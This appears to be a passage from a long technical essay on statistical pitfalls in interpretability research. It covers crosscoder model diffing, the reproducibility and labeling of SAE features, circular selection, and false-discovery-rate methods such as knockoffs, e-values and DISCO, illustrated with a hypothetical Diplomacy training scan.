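In "latent decoupling", the concept is present in both models, but the crosscoder represents it with different features in each. The L1 penalty is the same for two one-model features as for a single shared one, so it doesn't prevent the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of "chat-only" and "base-only" features that pointed in exactly the same direction. Such a pair would make it look as though fine-tuning had removed a concept and added an identical one.

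Their test, latent scaling, finds the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations, does the same for the chat model, and divides the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. The team calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed, to detect decoupling, and for the part it had missed, to detect shrinkage. They counted a feature as chat-specific if the ratio was below 0.5 for the reconstructed part and below 0.2 for the missed part, and most of the 3,176 features failed this test.

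Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active, largely solved both problems. BatchTopK puts no direct penalty on length, and two features for one concept use up two of the limited places. The team added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the top 3,176 features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap between the two models' outputs over the first few tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, how chat-specific a feature looked did not predict its effect. Even a BatchTopK crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires in different places.

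Some later crosscoders are designed to find more differences between models, which makes false ones more likely. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model in advance. Reserving 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 features produces about 6,550 "exclusive" features even if the two models are identical. In simulations with known concepts, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false positives. They argue that this is worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false one.

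*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) tests for false differences by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature's score is the length of its direction in one copy divided by the sum of its lengths in both, so a perfectly shared feature scores 0.5. All the scores that could have shown a difference fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This result rules out a crude fault, but the comparison is the easiest possible null because identical copies produce identical activations on every text. A harder test would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on ordinary text.

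The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0% across ten fine-tuned models, against 40% to 60% for other methods. But it counts a false positive when a method finds no working feature for a model, which is a miss. The team's test of the top three features for each model is more relevant. In most cases, only the first feature had a systematic effect on the fine-tuned behavior, so by that standard two of the three candidates were false.

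### Would another SAE have the same feature?

A trend in one SAE feature is hard to interpret if a second SAE, trained on the same model, has no matching feature. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as recovered if it had the same best match by two criteria and a cosine similarity above 0.7 on both. For one common type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share recovered was 2.2% with 5 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, so good reconstruction does not mean individual features are reproducible.

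Looser matches can be very misleading. In one pair with moderate similarity, the smaller SAE's feature responded to medical words, while its match in the larger SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests the SAEs started from the same random weights. SAEs with different starting weights would probably agree less.

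The sparsity setting, which limits how many features an SAE can use at a time, also affects what each feature represents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE that could use 11 features at a time learned all the concepts correctly. When the limit was five, every feature became a mixture of correlated concepts. Training favored these mixtures because their reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct concepts under the same limit. In two real language models, the best setting was around 200 active features, while many public SAEs use fewer than 100.

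A feature that responds to more than one concept can make a trend in one look like a trend in another. If a feature for ultimatums also fires on some formal language, it will rise when the agent becomes more formal, even if the number of ultimatums stays the same. Repeating the scan with a differently trained SAE would help detect this. The feature numbers will not match between the two SAEs, but a real trend should appear again in features that fire on the same passages.

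### Controls with nothing to find

The simplest negative control samples one checkpoint repeatedly. For the Diplomacy scan, the team could draw 900 records from a single checkpoint, assign them step numbers from 1 to 25, and run the whole pipeline. Every hypothesis the pipeline then reported would be false. If the judge scored these records alongside the real ones, step by step, the control would also reveal any update to the judge. It can't detect problems with length, prompts or a poorly fitting SAE, since those stay the same within one checkpoint.

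Using the same prompts at every checkpoint removes changes in the prompt mix. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes running the same 115 neutral prompts at every checkpoint and averaging the activations over all of them before applying the SAE, which gives one reading per checkpoint. Applying the SAE to each prompt separately would also show how much the reading varies and better detect features that fire on only a few prompts. For Diplomacy, the prompts could be saved game positions from both early and late in training. If the late agent uses more imperial language than the early agent in the same positions, its better game results can't explain the increase.

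Fixed text can separate changes in what a model writes from changes in how its activations register. The method is to run early and late text through both the early and the late model. Here are invented scores per token for one feature:

| | Early text | Late text |
|---|---|---|
| **Early model** | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| **Late model** | 1.6 | 1.7 |

An ordinary scan would report only the rise from 1.0 to 1.7. In the table, the change in the text accounts for 0.1 of that rise, and the other 0.6 appears even when the text is identical. That 0.6 could come from a change in what the model represents or from the SAE's poor fit. An SAE trained on both models would help distinguish the two.

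Answers to the same prompt can get longer over training, so length needs a separate control. Sampling the same number of tokens at random from each record makes sums, maxima and "ever active" scores comparable. Taking the first 500 tokens doesn't work, because it compares a whole message from early in training with only the opening of a later one. Comparing only records of similar length could hide a real increase in a behavior. For example, if the agent writes at length mainly when it is making threats, the short records from late in training will contain unusually few threats.

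## What can go wrong when features are named after they are selected?

Even a trend that is real, repeatable and correctly measured is only a change in a numbered feature until the feature has a name. In most scans, a language model writes the name. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature fired. They then gave 40 short passages per feature to Llama 3.1 70B, with the firing tokens marked, and asked it for a brief description of the pattern. At their figure of $200 per million features, labeling all 262,144 features in the Diplomacy scan would cost about $52.

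### The strongest passages are not typical

Many pipelines show the labeler only the passages where a feature fires most strongly. Suppose that, in a set of games, a feature fires with activation 10 on 100 passages of imperial role-play and with activation 2 on 900 passages of ordinary formal language. The 20 strongest passages are all role-play, so the label will be "imperial role-play". But formal language contributes 1,800 of the total activation of 2,800, or 64%, so the feature's summed score depends more on formality than on role-play.

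Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly were more specific but missed more of its weak activations. Labels written from the whole range of activations covered the weak ones better but were sometimes too broad to mean much. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that early work found SAE features especially interpretable at their highest activations, which are the ones most labelers look at.

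A feature's label also depends on the text used to choose it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that in one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 of BERT, an early language model, strongly suggested song titles. In 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia-based dataset, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), gives an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Researchers designed SAEs to reduce this mixing, and SAE features get better label scores than neurons. But the early and late text of a training run are also two different datasets, so a label based on late passages may not describe what the feature responded to earlier.

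Some features have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages where it fires share no obvious property. An LLM asked what those passages have in common will still produce a description.

### How well do labels predict activation?

Researchers usually score a label by having a second LLM use it to predict where the feature fires. People can do the same task. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a medical search model, and their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. Those features came from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, so this result is close to the best that labels can do.

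A single label's score is very unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models several times, using a different random draw of passages each time. On the most stable of their four measures, the correlation between two scores for the same feature was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as they would by chance. Rewording the labels made little difference, so the instability came mainly from the passages. The average score across all features hardly changed, so a team can report a respectable average without knowing which of its labels are good.

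In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a different problem in a test called fuzzing, where the scorer sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the marked words fit the label. On stored results for 500 features of GPT-2 small, LLM scorers had an accuracy of 83.8%. A rule that ignored the label and only counted the marks reached 96.9%, because the software had put more marks on passages where the feature was inactive. This rule relied on the number of marks in those passages. A version that didn't use that number, and was fixed in advance, scored 90.2% on new features, compared with 84.4% for the LLMs.

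The LLMs do not seem to have used this cue, since removing it left one scorer's accuracy unchanged. But 84% accuracy is weak evidence for a label when a rule that doesn't use the label does better. Chen also tested a commercial model on passages without such cues. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.33 on average when it had the right label, and at 0.01 when it had another feature's label. Labels therefore carry information about activation, though a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

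Features can also miss much of what their labels describe. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had an LLM write new passages similar to those where a feature fires, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human annotators, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. The 82 features are only 6% of the well-labeled ones, but the team had already excluded 79% of its original sample because the features were rare or stopped firing when the team shortened the passages. A feature that misses many cases of a behavior could fire more often later in training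 because it detects more of them, even if the behavior has not become more common.

### "Reasoning features" that respond to a few words

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested a popular kind of label much more rigorously. Several research groups had looked for features that fire more on written reasoning than on other text, and had interpreted them as part of how models reason. Ma and colleagues selected features in the same way. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference between the dataset and ordinary web text. One dataset contained difficult mathematics problems with worked reasoning, and the other contained general questions. A trend scan selects features similarly, but compares late text with early text.

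For each feature, the team found the words and short phrases that activated it most in the reasoning text. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages of web text, each 64 tokens long, and compared the activations with those on 500 passages without insertions. They tried eight ways of inserting the words, such as putting three at the start, and kept the one with the largest effect. They counted the feature as at least weakly driven by words if its average activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, with p < 0.05.

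They then gave a sample of the remaining features to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini guessed what each feature responded to, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it, and reworded reasoning passages to stop them from activating it. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early after three successes of each kind.

| Model | Features driven by words | Remaining features tested | Judged genuine |
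|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 117 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 40 | 0 |

The main experiment covered the first three models, which account for 248 of the tested features. One supposed reasoning feature fired strongly on a plan to pack china by wrapping the plates "separately" and the cups "individually". Another fired on a first-person account of filtering a colony's water supply, apparently because the account contained words such as "effectively" and "comprehensively".

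The insertion result is solid, but the percentages depend on how large an effect must be to count. Picking the best of eight methods adds few false cases, because with 500 passages on each side, chance would produce a rise of 0.2 standard deviations less than once in 1,000 tries. But 0.2 is a small effect, and if only effects of at least 0.8 count, the range in the main experiment drops from 45–90% to 23–66%. The contrast passages had no insertions. Inserting random words into them would have shown how much of the rise comes from disrupting a passage rather than from the particular words.

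The zeros in the last column are less informative than they look, because Gemini had up to 50 attempts of each kind and needed only three successes. Even a feature that failed on just 6% of these attempts would be expected to fail the test. The study did not run the procedure on features with an accepted meaning, such as one for French text, to show that a correct label can pass. Some of the rewordings removed the reasoning along with the style, including one that just lists uses of machine learning in healthcare. A fairer test would use a fixed number of counterexamples and compare each feature's failure rate with that of a well-understood feature.

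Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might capture words more readily than reasoning. Suppose the word "wait" contributes a signal of strength 1 in one fixed direction, while the reasoning contributes an equally strong signal spread over 100 directions that vary from text to text, with a strength of about 0.1 in each. If the SAE's sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from the strength in every direction, the word keeps 0.8 of its strength, but most of the reasoning's small contributions fall to zero. By the paper's formula, only about 1% of the reasoning signal's energy remains, compared with 64% for the word. The example is idealized and leaves open whether many features together could represent reasoning, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

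The team also steered one model with its top three features. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. This drop is weak evidence that the labels are right, because strong steering in almost any direction could make a model worse.

### Reasoning backward from activity to meaning

Brain researchers have made the same kind of mistake. In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack criticized a habit he called reverse inference. Researchers would see activity in a brain region during a task and conclude that people were, say, processing language, because earlier language studies had activated that region. This only works if the region is much less active when people are doing other things. By Bayes' theorem:

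P(language | activity) = P(activity | language) × P(language) / P(activity)

Poldrack checked a database of imaging results for Broca's area, a brain region known for its role in language. The region was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that did not. If a comparison has a 50% chance of involving language, finding activity in Broca's area raises that chance only to 69%.

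A feature's label may describe only a minority of the passages in which it fires. Suppose imperial role-play occurs in 1% of passages, and a feature labeled "imperial role-play" fires in 80% of those and in 2% of all others. The feature fires in 2.78% of passages overall, and only 29% of those contain role-play. If the agent then becomes more formal, and the feature's firing rate on other passages rises from 2% to 3%, the feature fires over a third more often without any increase in role-play. Tests of the label can easily miss this problem. In a test set with equal numbers of role-play and other passages, role-play would account for 98% of the firings, so the label would look accurate.

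Brain researchers built databases of thousands of studies to estimate how often a region is active when a particular mental process is not occurring. The equivalent estimate is much easier for an SAE feature, because researchers can measure its activity on as much ordinary text as they like.

### Labels chosen to fit the trend

A second dispute in brain imaging was about using the same data to choose a result and then to measure it. In 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals the year before and found at least one such circular analysis in 42% of them. They recommended selecting with one part of the data and testing with another.

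The same year, Edward Vul and colleagues questioned studies that reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion, which seemed too high for such noisy measurements. They surveyed the researchers and found that more than half had selected the points in the brain with the strongest correlations, then reported the correlations at those same points. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues replied that the studies had corrected for multiple tests when they looked for a relationship, and that describing its size afterward was not a second test. Tal Yarkoni argued that small samples were the main cause, because only a huge correlation can pass a strict threshold in a small study. These positions are compatible, because a corrected test can show that a relationship exists even when the reported size is far too large.

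Geneticists call this inflation the winner's curse. Suppose many features in the Diplomacy scan have a true correlation of 0.10 with training step. In a sample of 900 independent records, their measured correlations would vary around 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.033. The Bonferroni cutoff was about 0.17, so only 1% or 2% of these features would pass, and their measured correlations would average about 0.18. A team that trusted this figure might plan a follow-up with 240 new records, expecting an 80% chance of detecting the trend at p < 0.05. The real chance would be about one in three. A feature with a true correlation of 0.25 would nearly always pass, so its measured correlation would have almost no inflation.

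Labels can be circular in the same way. Suppose an LLM considers 20 candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best separates ten passages where the feature fired from ten where it did not. If all 20 descriptions are no better than coin flips, the best will still get about 14 of the 20 passages right. On 20 new passages, it would get ten right on average. The Diplomacy judge test had a related flaw, because one passage in each pair was chosen based on where the feature had fired.

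The expected story can also influence the label. Suppose a feature responds to formal address, and that late in training the agent's formal messages are also full of imperial language. An LLM that reads late passages will probably name the feature after the imperial language, because it is more striking. A rise in imperial keywords over the run does little to support that label, since any two rising series will correlate. Yan and colleagues' keyword counts show that imperial language increased. To show that the features respond to it, the team would need to compare passages from the same step and check that the features fire on the ones with imperial language.

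Keeping only the features that sound interesting can favor wrong labels as well as chance trends, because a wrong label can make a dull feature sound interesting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If 3% of the correct labels and 15% of the wrong ones sound interesting enough to keep, the filter passes 27 correct labels and 15 wrong ones, and the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 36%. The original p-values cannot account for this, because they concern only whether each feature changed, whatever its label.

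Merging features into a theme adds another claim. If each of four features has a 95% chance of having a real trend and a 90% chance of having a correct label, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four trends are real and all four labels are correct is only 53%. A theme therefore needs its own test on new data.

The more appealing of two descriptions can be the less accurate one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compared ordinary SAE features with features computed from the average activations over a whole turn of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the turn-level features as the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the turn-level ones.

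### Testing a label on new passages

The easiest safeguard is to hide the trend from the LLM that labels the feature. The LLM can read equal numbers of early and late passages in random order, without step numbers and without being told whether the feature rose or fell. It may still recognize late text, but this removes the most direct way for expectations about the trend to influence the label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from the feature's direction instead of from passages, though its pipeline still uses marked passages to screen reference labels.

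The label then needs to be tested on passages that were not used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a good design for this, with one set of articles for writing labels and a separate set for testing them. Each test includes up to 50 passages from across the range of activations, including weak ones, and 50 random passages where the feature is silent. A harder version uses silent passages where a similar feature fires, which catches labels that are too broad. Two LLMs from different developers write labels, and each tests the other's. If a test marks words, the silent passages should be marked in the same pattern as the active ones, as in *Semantic Regexes* (2025), so that counting marks does not reveal which passages are active. Because single scores are so unstable, a team should also repeat the test with several draws of passages.

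A label's wording has to stay fixed once testing starts. If "imperial role-play" fails and someone changes it to "grand or formal language", the new label needs to be tested on new passages. So do labels that people correct by hand.

How the team splits the data matters as much as how much of it they hold out. A Diplomacy record of 50,000 tokens contains about 200 passages of 250 tokens. If the team assigned passages at random to labeling and testing, nearly every game would contribute to both. A label based on one game's running joke about Napoleon would then do well on the test passages from that game. The team should instead assign whole games to labeling or testing, and keep games that share a random seed together. To support a claim about the training method, they should write the label using one training run and test it on passages from another. Splitting by game is hardest for rare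 features, since a feature that fires in only ten games leaves five for labeling and five for testing.

### Why names have to come afterward

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by fixing a list of concepts before the scan, but then they would find only changes they had already thought of. An unexpected change can't be named until someone looks at it. Without naming the feature, a team could still track it by its number in a new run, provided they used the same SAE, but they could not look for the behavior in the games themselves, describe it to another team or work out why the reward might encourage it.

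A name written after a feature is selected can still be useful. In the Diplomacy run, the name of the duplicate-message feature led the researchers to the duplicate diary entries, and it was easy to check because a simple program can count duplicates. "Imperial role-play" is vaguer, but a team can still write down what qualifies and have judges look for it in new games without using the feature. Some discovery pipelines test the written hypothesis directly in this way. If the feature rose in every new run but the judges found no increase in role-play, the trend would be real but the name would be wrong.

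## Do discovery methods with controlled error rates work?

Several recent methods search for features or behaviors that nobody specified in advance while limiting the expected share of false findings. In the experiments in their own papers, that share mostly stays within the limit. But the limit applies only to the exact statement each method tests, which is often narrower than the conclusion people draw from the result.

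### A fake copy of every feature

Enkhbayar, who criticized SAE research for reporting uncorrected correlations, proposes "knockoffs" as a remedy. The experiment used 4,096 sentences from movie reviews to look for which of 512 SAE features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, carry information about whether a sentence is positive or negative.

A knockoff is a column of synthetic values with the same correlations to the other features as the original, generated without looking at the sentiment labels. Enkhbayar fitted one logistic regression to all the originals and knockoffs together, with a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. Each feature's score, W, is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If a feature adds nothing about sentiment, its knockoff is just as likely to get the larger coefficient, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number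 of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are chance findings. For a 10% FDR, the method uses the lowest threshold t that satisfies:

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower, because 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is 10.1%. The method needs no p-values, and its guarantee holds even when features are correlated.

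Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The regression doesn't support the second conclusion, because it tests whether a feature adds information once the other 511 are known. If two features both fire on "terrible", each makes the other redundant, and the regression may drop one even though it tracks sentiment well. A feature unrelated to sentiment isn't necessarily noise either, since it may be excellent at detecting something else, such as legal language.

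The 75% figure is roughly right if it refers only to what each feature adds. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Useless features split evenly between positive and negative scores, which suggests that at most about 360 features are useless and at least 150 are useful. However, it is a mistake to call the features that are not useful in this sense noise.

Two other readings of the scores are doubtful. Enkhbayar describes the features with the most negative scores as misleading, but useless features should have negative scores half the time, and the method relies on this. The selected features' average score was 5.40 times the average size of the rejected features' scores. The paper says ratios of 2 to 3 are usually considered meaningful, but if all the scores were bell-curve noise, comparing the top quarter with the rest would give a ratio of about 2.

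The 10% guarantee also requires knockoffs to be statistically interchangeable with the originals. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve with matching correlations, whereas a typical SAE feature is exactly zero on most texts. One of the top features fired on only 5.2% of sentences, but its knockoff would have a different nonzero value on almost every sentence, so the two would be easy to tell apart. We can't tell from theory whether this mismatch lets too many features through or too few. Rerunning the method with shuffled sentiment labels would help to find out, because the method should then nearly always select nothing.

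Finally, the method needs more texts than features to estimate the correlations reliably, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features. Selecting them without using the labels doesn't bias the test, but the 25% figure can't be extended to the other 98% of features. With 900 Diplomacy records, knockoffs could cover fewer than 900 of 262,144 features. Keeping only the most active ones would remove most of the rare behaviors that make a scan worthwhile.

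### Propose on some prompts, test on others

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids testing huge numbers of features by testing only written hypotheses. The method gives two models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A cheaper LLM, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, then scores from 0 to 100 how well answers to new prompts fit the hypothesis's description of the first model. A rank test checks whether the first model's answers get higher scores, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% corrects for the number of hypotheses.

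The search doesn't have to control false discoveries, because the test uses new prompts. The correction for multiple testing is also much milder. With 135 hypotheses, even the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0004, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ for the Diplomacy features.

To test whether the pipeline finds a known difference, the team compared Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a copy instructed to answer like a particular kind of person, such as a believer in Hinduism or someone "interested in acquiring power". They planted 36 such personas, one at a time, and ran the pipeline four times for each. Each run produced 35 hypotheses from prompts about the other personas. On average, 34.6 of the 35 passed, but only 65% of the prompt groups yielded a hypothesis that named the planted persona. The hypotheses that did not name it still separated the two models well, with an average AUC of 0.90, compared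 with 0.96 for those that did.

A significant hypothesis can therefore misname the cause. Pope and colleagues say that the hypotheses that missed usually described related but less specific traits. Many of these misses may be due to the instruction, which also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own. In the paper's example, the ordinary model responds that as an AI it has no personal opinions, while the other answers as a Hindu. A hypothesis that one model is neutral and the other gives personal views would be accurate for almost any persona. Giving the comparison model the same instruction without a persona would have removed this difference.

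The 65% is an average over cases that range from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for wanting to influence the world. It also depends on an LLM judge, which agreed with two of the researchers on 83% and 77% of 60 hypotheses. Those two agreed with each other on 77%.

The hypotheses are often long and combine several differences. One accurate clause can be enough for a hypothesis to pass the test, even if the other clauses are wrong. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that passing doesn't mean every clause accurately explains why the models differ.

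The team then applied the pipeline to three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs:

| Change | Persona prompts (of 135) | Sentence completions (of 50) | Questions about misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

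Editing ten facts in a model barely changed its answers to standard yes-or-no persona questions, but the pipeline found that the edited model often drifted into discussing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the answer to a question. The number of findings depends on the judge, though. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, 29.3 hypotheses about the edited model passed with the main judge, 14.0 with a Gemini model and 16.7 with GPT-5 nano.

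The significance test also treats judgments as independent, which they may not be. For the Harry Potter model, each hypothesis received 400 judgments, but the questions about misconceptions were in groups that averaged only about 54 questions, so many judgments concerned different answers to the same question.

Pope and colleagues use the zero in the table as evidence that the pipeline doesn't produce false findings. The result is encouraging, since each run tested 135 hypotheses. But three clean runs can't establish a low error rate, because a method that produced false findings in 20% of such comparisons would still give three clean runs about half the time. The Harry Potter comparison also isn't a true null, because the sentence completions showed that the models differ. Repeatedly comparing two batches of answers from one unchanged model would measure the error rate directly.

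### Evidence that can be multiplied

Pope and colleagues write their hypotheses first and then test each one once. An LLM agent exploring a model may instead try an idea, look at the results, and then decide whether to gather more data or move on. Ordinary p-values can't be used this way. For example, when there is no effect, the product of the p-values from two independent batches falls below 0.05 about 20% of the time.

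An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the money held by a bettor who starts with $1 and makes fair bets against the null. Evidence from each new batch multiplies the amount they already have. If the null is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, no matter how they decide when to stop, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

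One way to get an e-value is to convert a p-value with E = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.5 becomes 0.71. Two batches that each give p = 0.01 have a combined e-value of 25.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to such evidence. Their e-BH rule ranks K e-values from largest to smallest, and the cutoff at rank k is K/(αk), where α is the target FDR. As in the original procedure, everything up to the last rank that meets its cutoff passes. Here are the top five of ten invented e-values, with a target of 10%:

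| Rank | e-value | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 28 | 25 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 |

If the other five are all below 10, the first four hypotheses pass.

e-BH's guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof. If k hypotheses pass, each false discovery adds 1/k to the false share. Each also has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. The false share is therefore at most the sum of αE/K over all the true nulls. That sum averages at most α, because each true null's e-value averages at most 1, and averages add up in the same way whether or not the e-values move together. The guarantee therefore still holds when SAE features rise in groups, though individual scans can still contain many false findings.

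However, e-BH is less sensitive. Benjamini–Hochberg passed four of the ten p-values in the earlier example at a 5% target. Converted with κ = 0.5, the smallest p-value, 0.001, becomes an e-value of 15.8. The cutoff is 200 for a single discovery and 20 even if all ten pass, so e-BH makes no discoveries. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH on converted p-values will typically be no more powerful than the ordinary procedure. E-values are more useful when evidence arrives over time or when nobody knows how to calculate a valid p-value.

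### What DISCO hides from the agent

The e-BH proof treats K, the number of hypotheses, as fixed. An agent that explores freely may test more or fewer hypotheses depending on its early results, and the proof then fails because K depends on the e-values. A safe solution is to set K to the largest number of hypotheses the agent could test. But if that number is 100 and the agent tests only 40, every cutoff is 2.5 times higher than with a K of 40.

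*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DISCO, a Google DeepMind method that can use the actual number of hypotheses. An LLM agent proposes a hypothesis, such as that a model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English. DISCO queries the model, converts the result into an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running product by it. The agent then chooses whether to test that hypothesis again or propose another.

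DISCO restricts the agent in two ways. Freezing prevents it from testing a hypothesis further once the e-value reaches a fixed maximum (50 in the experiments) or the hypothesis has had a fixed number of rounds (three in the experiments). With binning, the agent sees only the range an e-value falls in, such as below 0.99 or between 0.99 and 50, and never sees the model's answers.

As a result, a false hypothesis can affect how many others the agent tests, but only through the range its e-value falls in. Simulation can estimate the average e-value of a false hypothesis that stays below 50, and DISCO adjusts the e-BH target to account for this average. There is still a small chance that a false hypothesis reaches 50, and in the experiments the bound on that chance averaged about 3% per run.

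Madras and colleagues tested DISCO with a 10% target on two text tasks and three image tasks. For one text task, they used three different agents, which makes seven settings in total. They also tried five LLM approaches without statistical tests, from asking a model to describe its own behavior to using an "investigator agent" that keeps a research log. The table shows some of the averages:

| Approach | Text: replicated / reported | Text: estimated FDR | Images: replicated / reported | Images: estimated FDR |
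|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 / 7.5 | 27% | 3.5 / 8.1 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 / 3.2 | 2% | 2.4 / 2.7 | 10% |
| Adaptive testing, K set to the maximum | 4.4 / 4.7 | 1% | 4.1 / 4.3 | 0% |
| Adaptive testing, accept any e-value above 10 | 7.9 / 8.4 | 1% | 5.9 / 6.1 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 / 7.4 | 0% | 6.9 / 7.1 | 1% |

Madras and colleagues summarize the FDRs of the uncorrected LLM approaches as 40% to 95%. In individual settings they ranged from 8% to 100%, so the reliability of an uncorrected search depends heavily on the agent and task. Adding e-BH brought the rate down to around the 10% target but lost an average of 36% of the true discoveries, partly because it used half the queries for testing instead of searching. The correction sometimes missed the target. In one image task, the estimated FDR was still 29% for hypotheses based on the model's descriptions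 of itself. The paper suggests that some of the hypotheses in such cases were not properly testable.

DISCO found over 60% more replicated behaviors than the same kind of adaptive testing with K set to the maximum. But a simple rule that accepts any hypothesis whose e-value passes 10 found just as many, averaging 7.0 per run across the seven settings. The rule has no FDR guarantee, and its FDR exceeded the target in simulations where real behaviors were sparse. In the tasks with real models, its estimated FDR was about 1%. DISCO's advantage over the rule is therefore the guarantee, but these tasks were not a demanding test of FDR control.

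Hiding the results from the agent does not seem to have hurt the search. In the text tasks, DISCO with binning found 8.9 replicated behaviors. A version that let the agent see exact e-values and details of the answers found 5.3, and its guarantee was weaker. In the image tasks, the two versions found nearly the same number.

### How the experiment decided what was true

Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviors, so Madras and colleagues judged findings by replication. They tested each reported behavior on 100 new queries and counted it as true if p was at most 0.05. This test can miss small but real effects. A behavior that occurs 55% of the time, when the null hypothesis is 50%, would pass only about a quarter of the time.

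They mainly estimated the FDR with Storey's method instead, which doubles the share of findings with a replication p-value above 0.5. This method is less likely to count a small real effect as false, but it exaggerates the FDR when findings point strongly in the wrong direction. If half the findings do, with p-values near 1, the estimate is 100%. In one image task, the replication threshold gave an FDR of 49% for self-described behaviors, while Storey's method gave 72%. On average the two methods mostly agreed, so the large gap between corrected and uncorrected approaches doesn't depend on which one is used.

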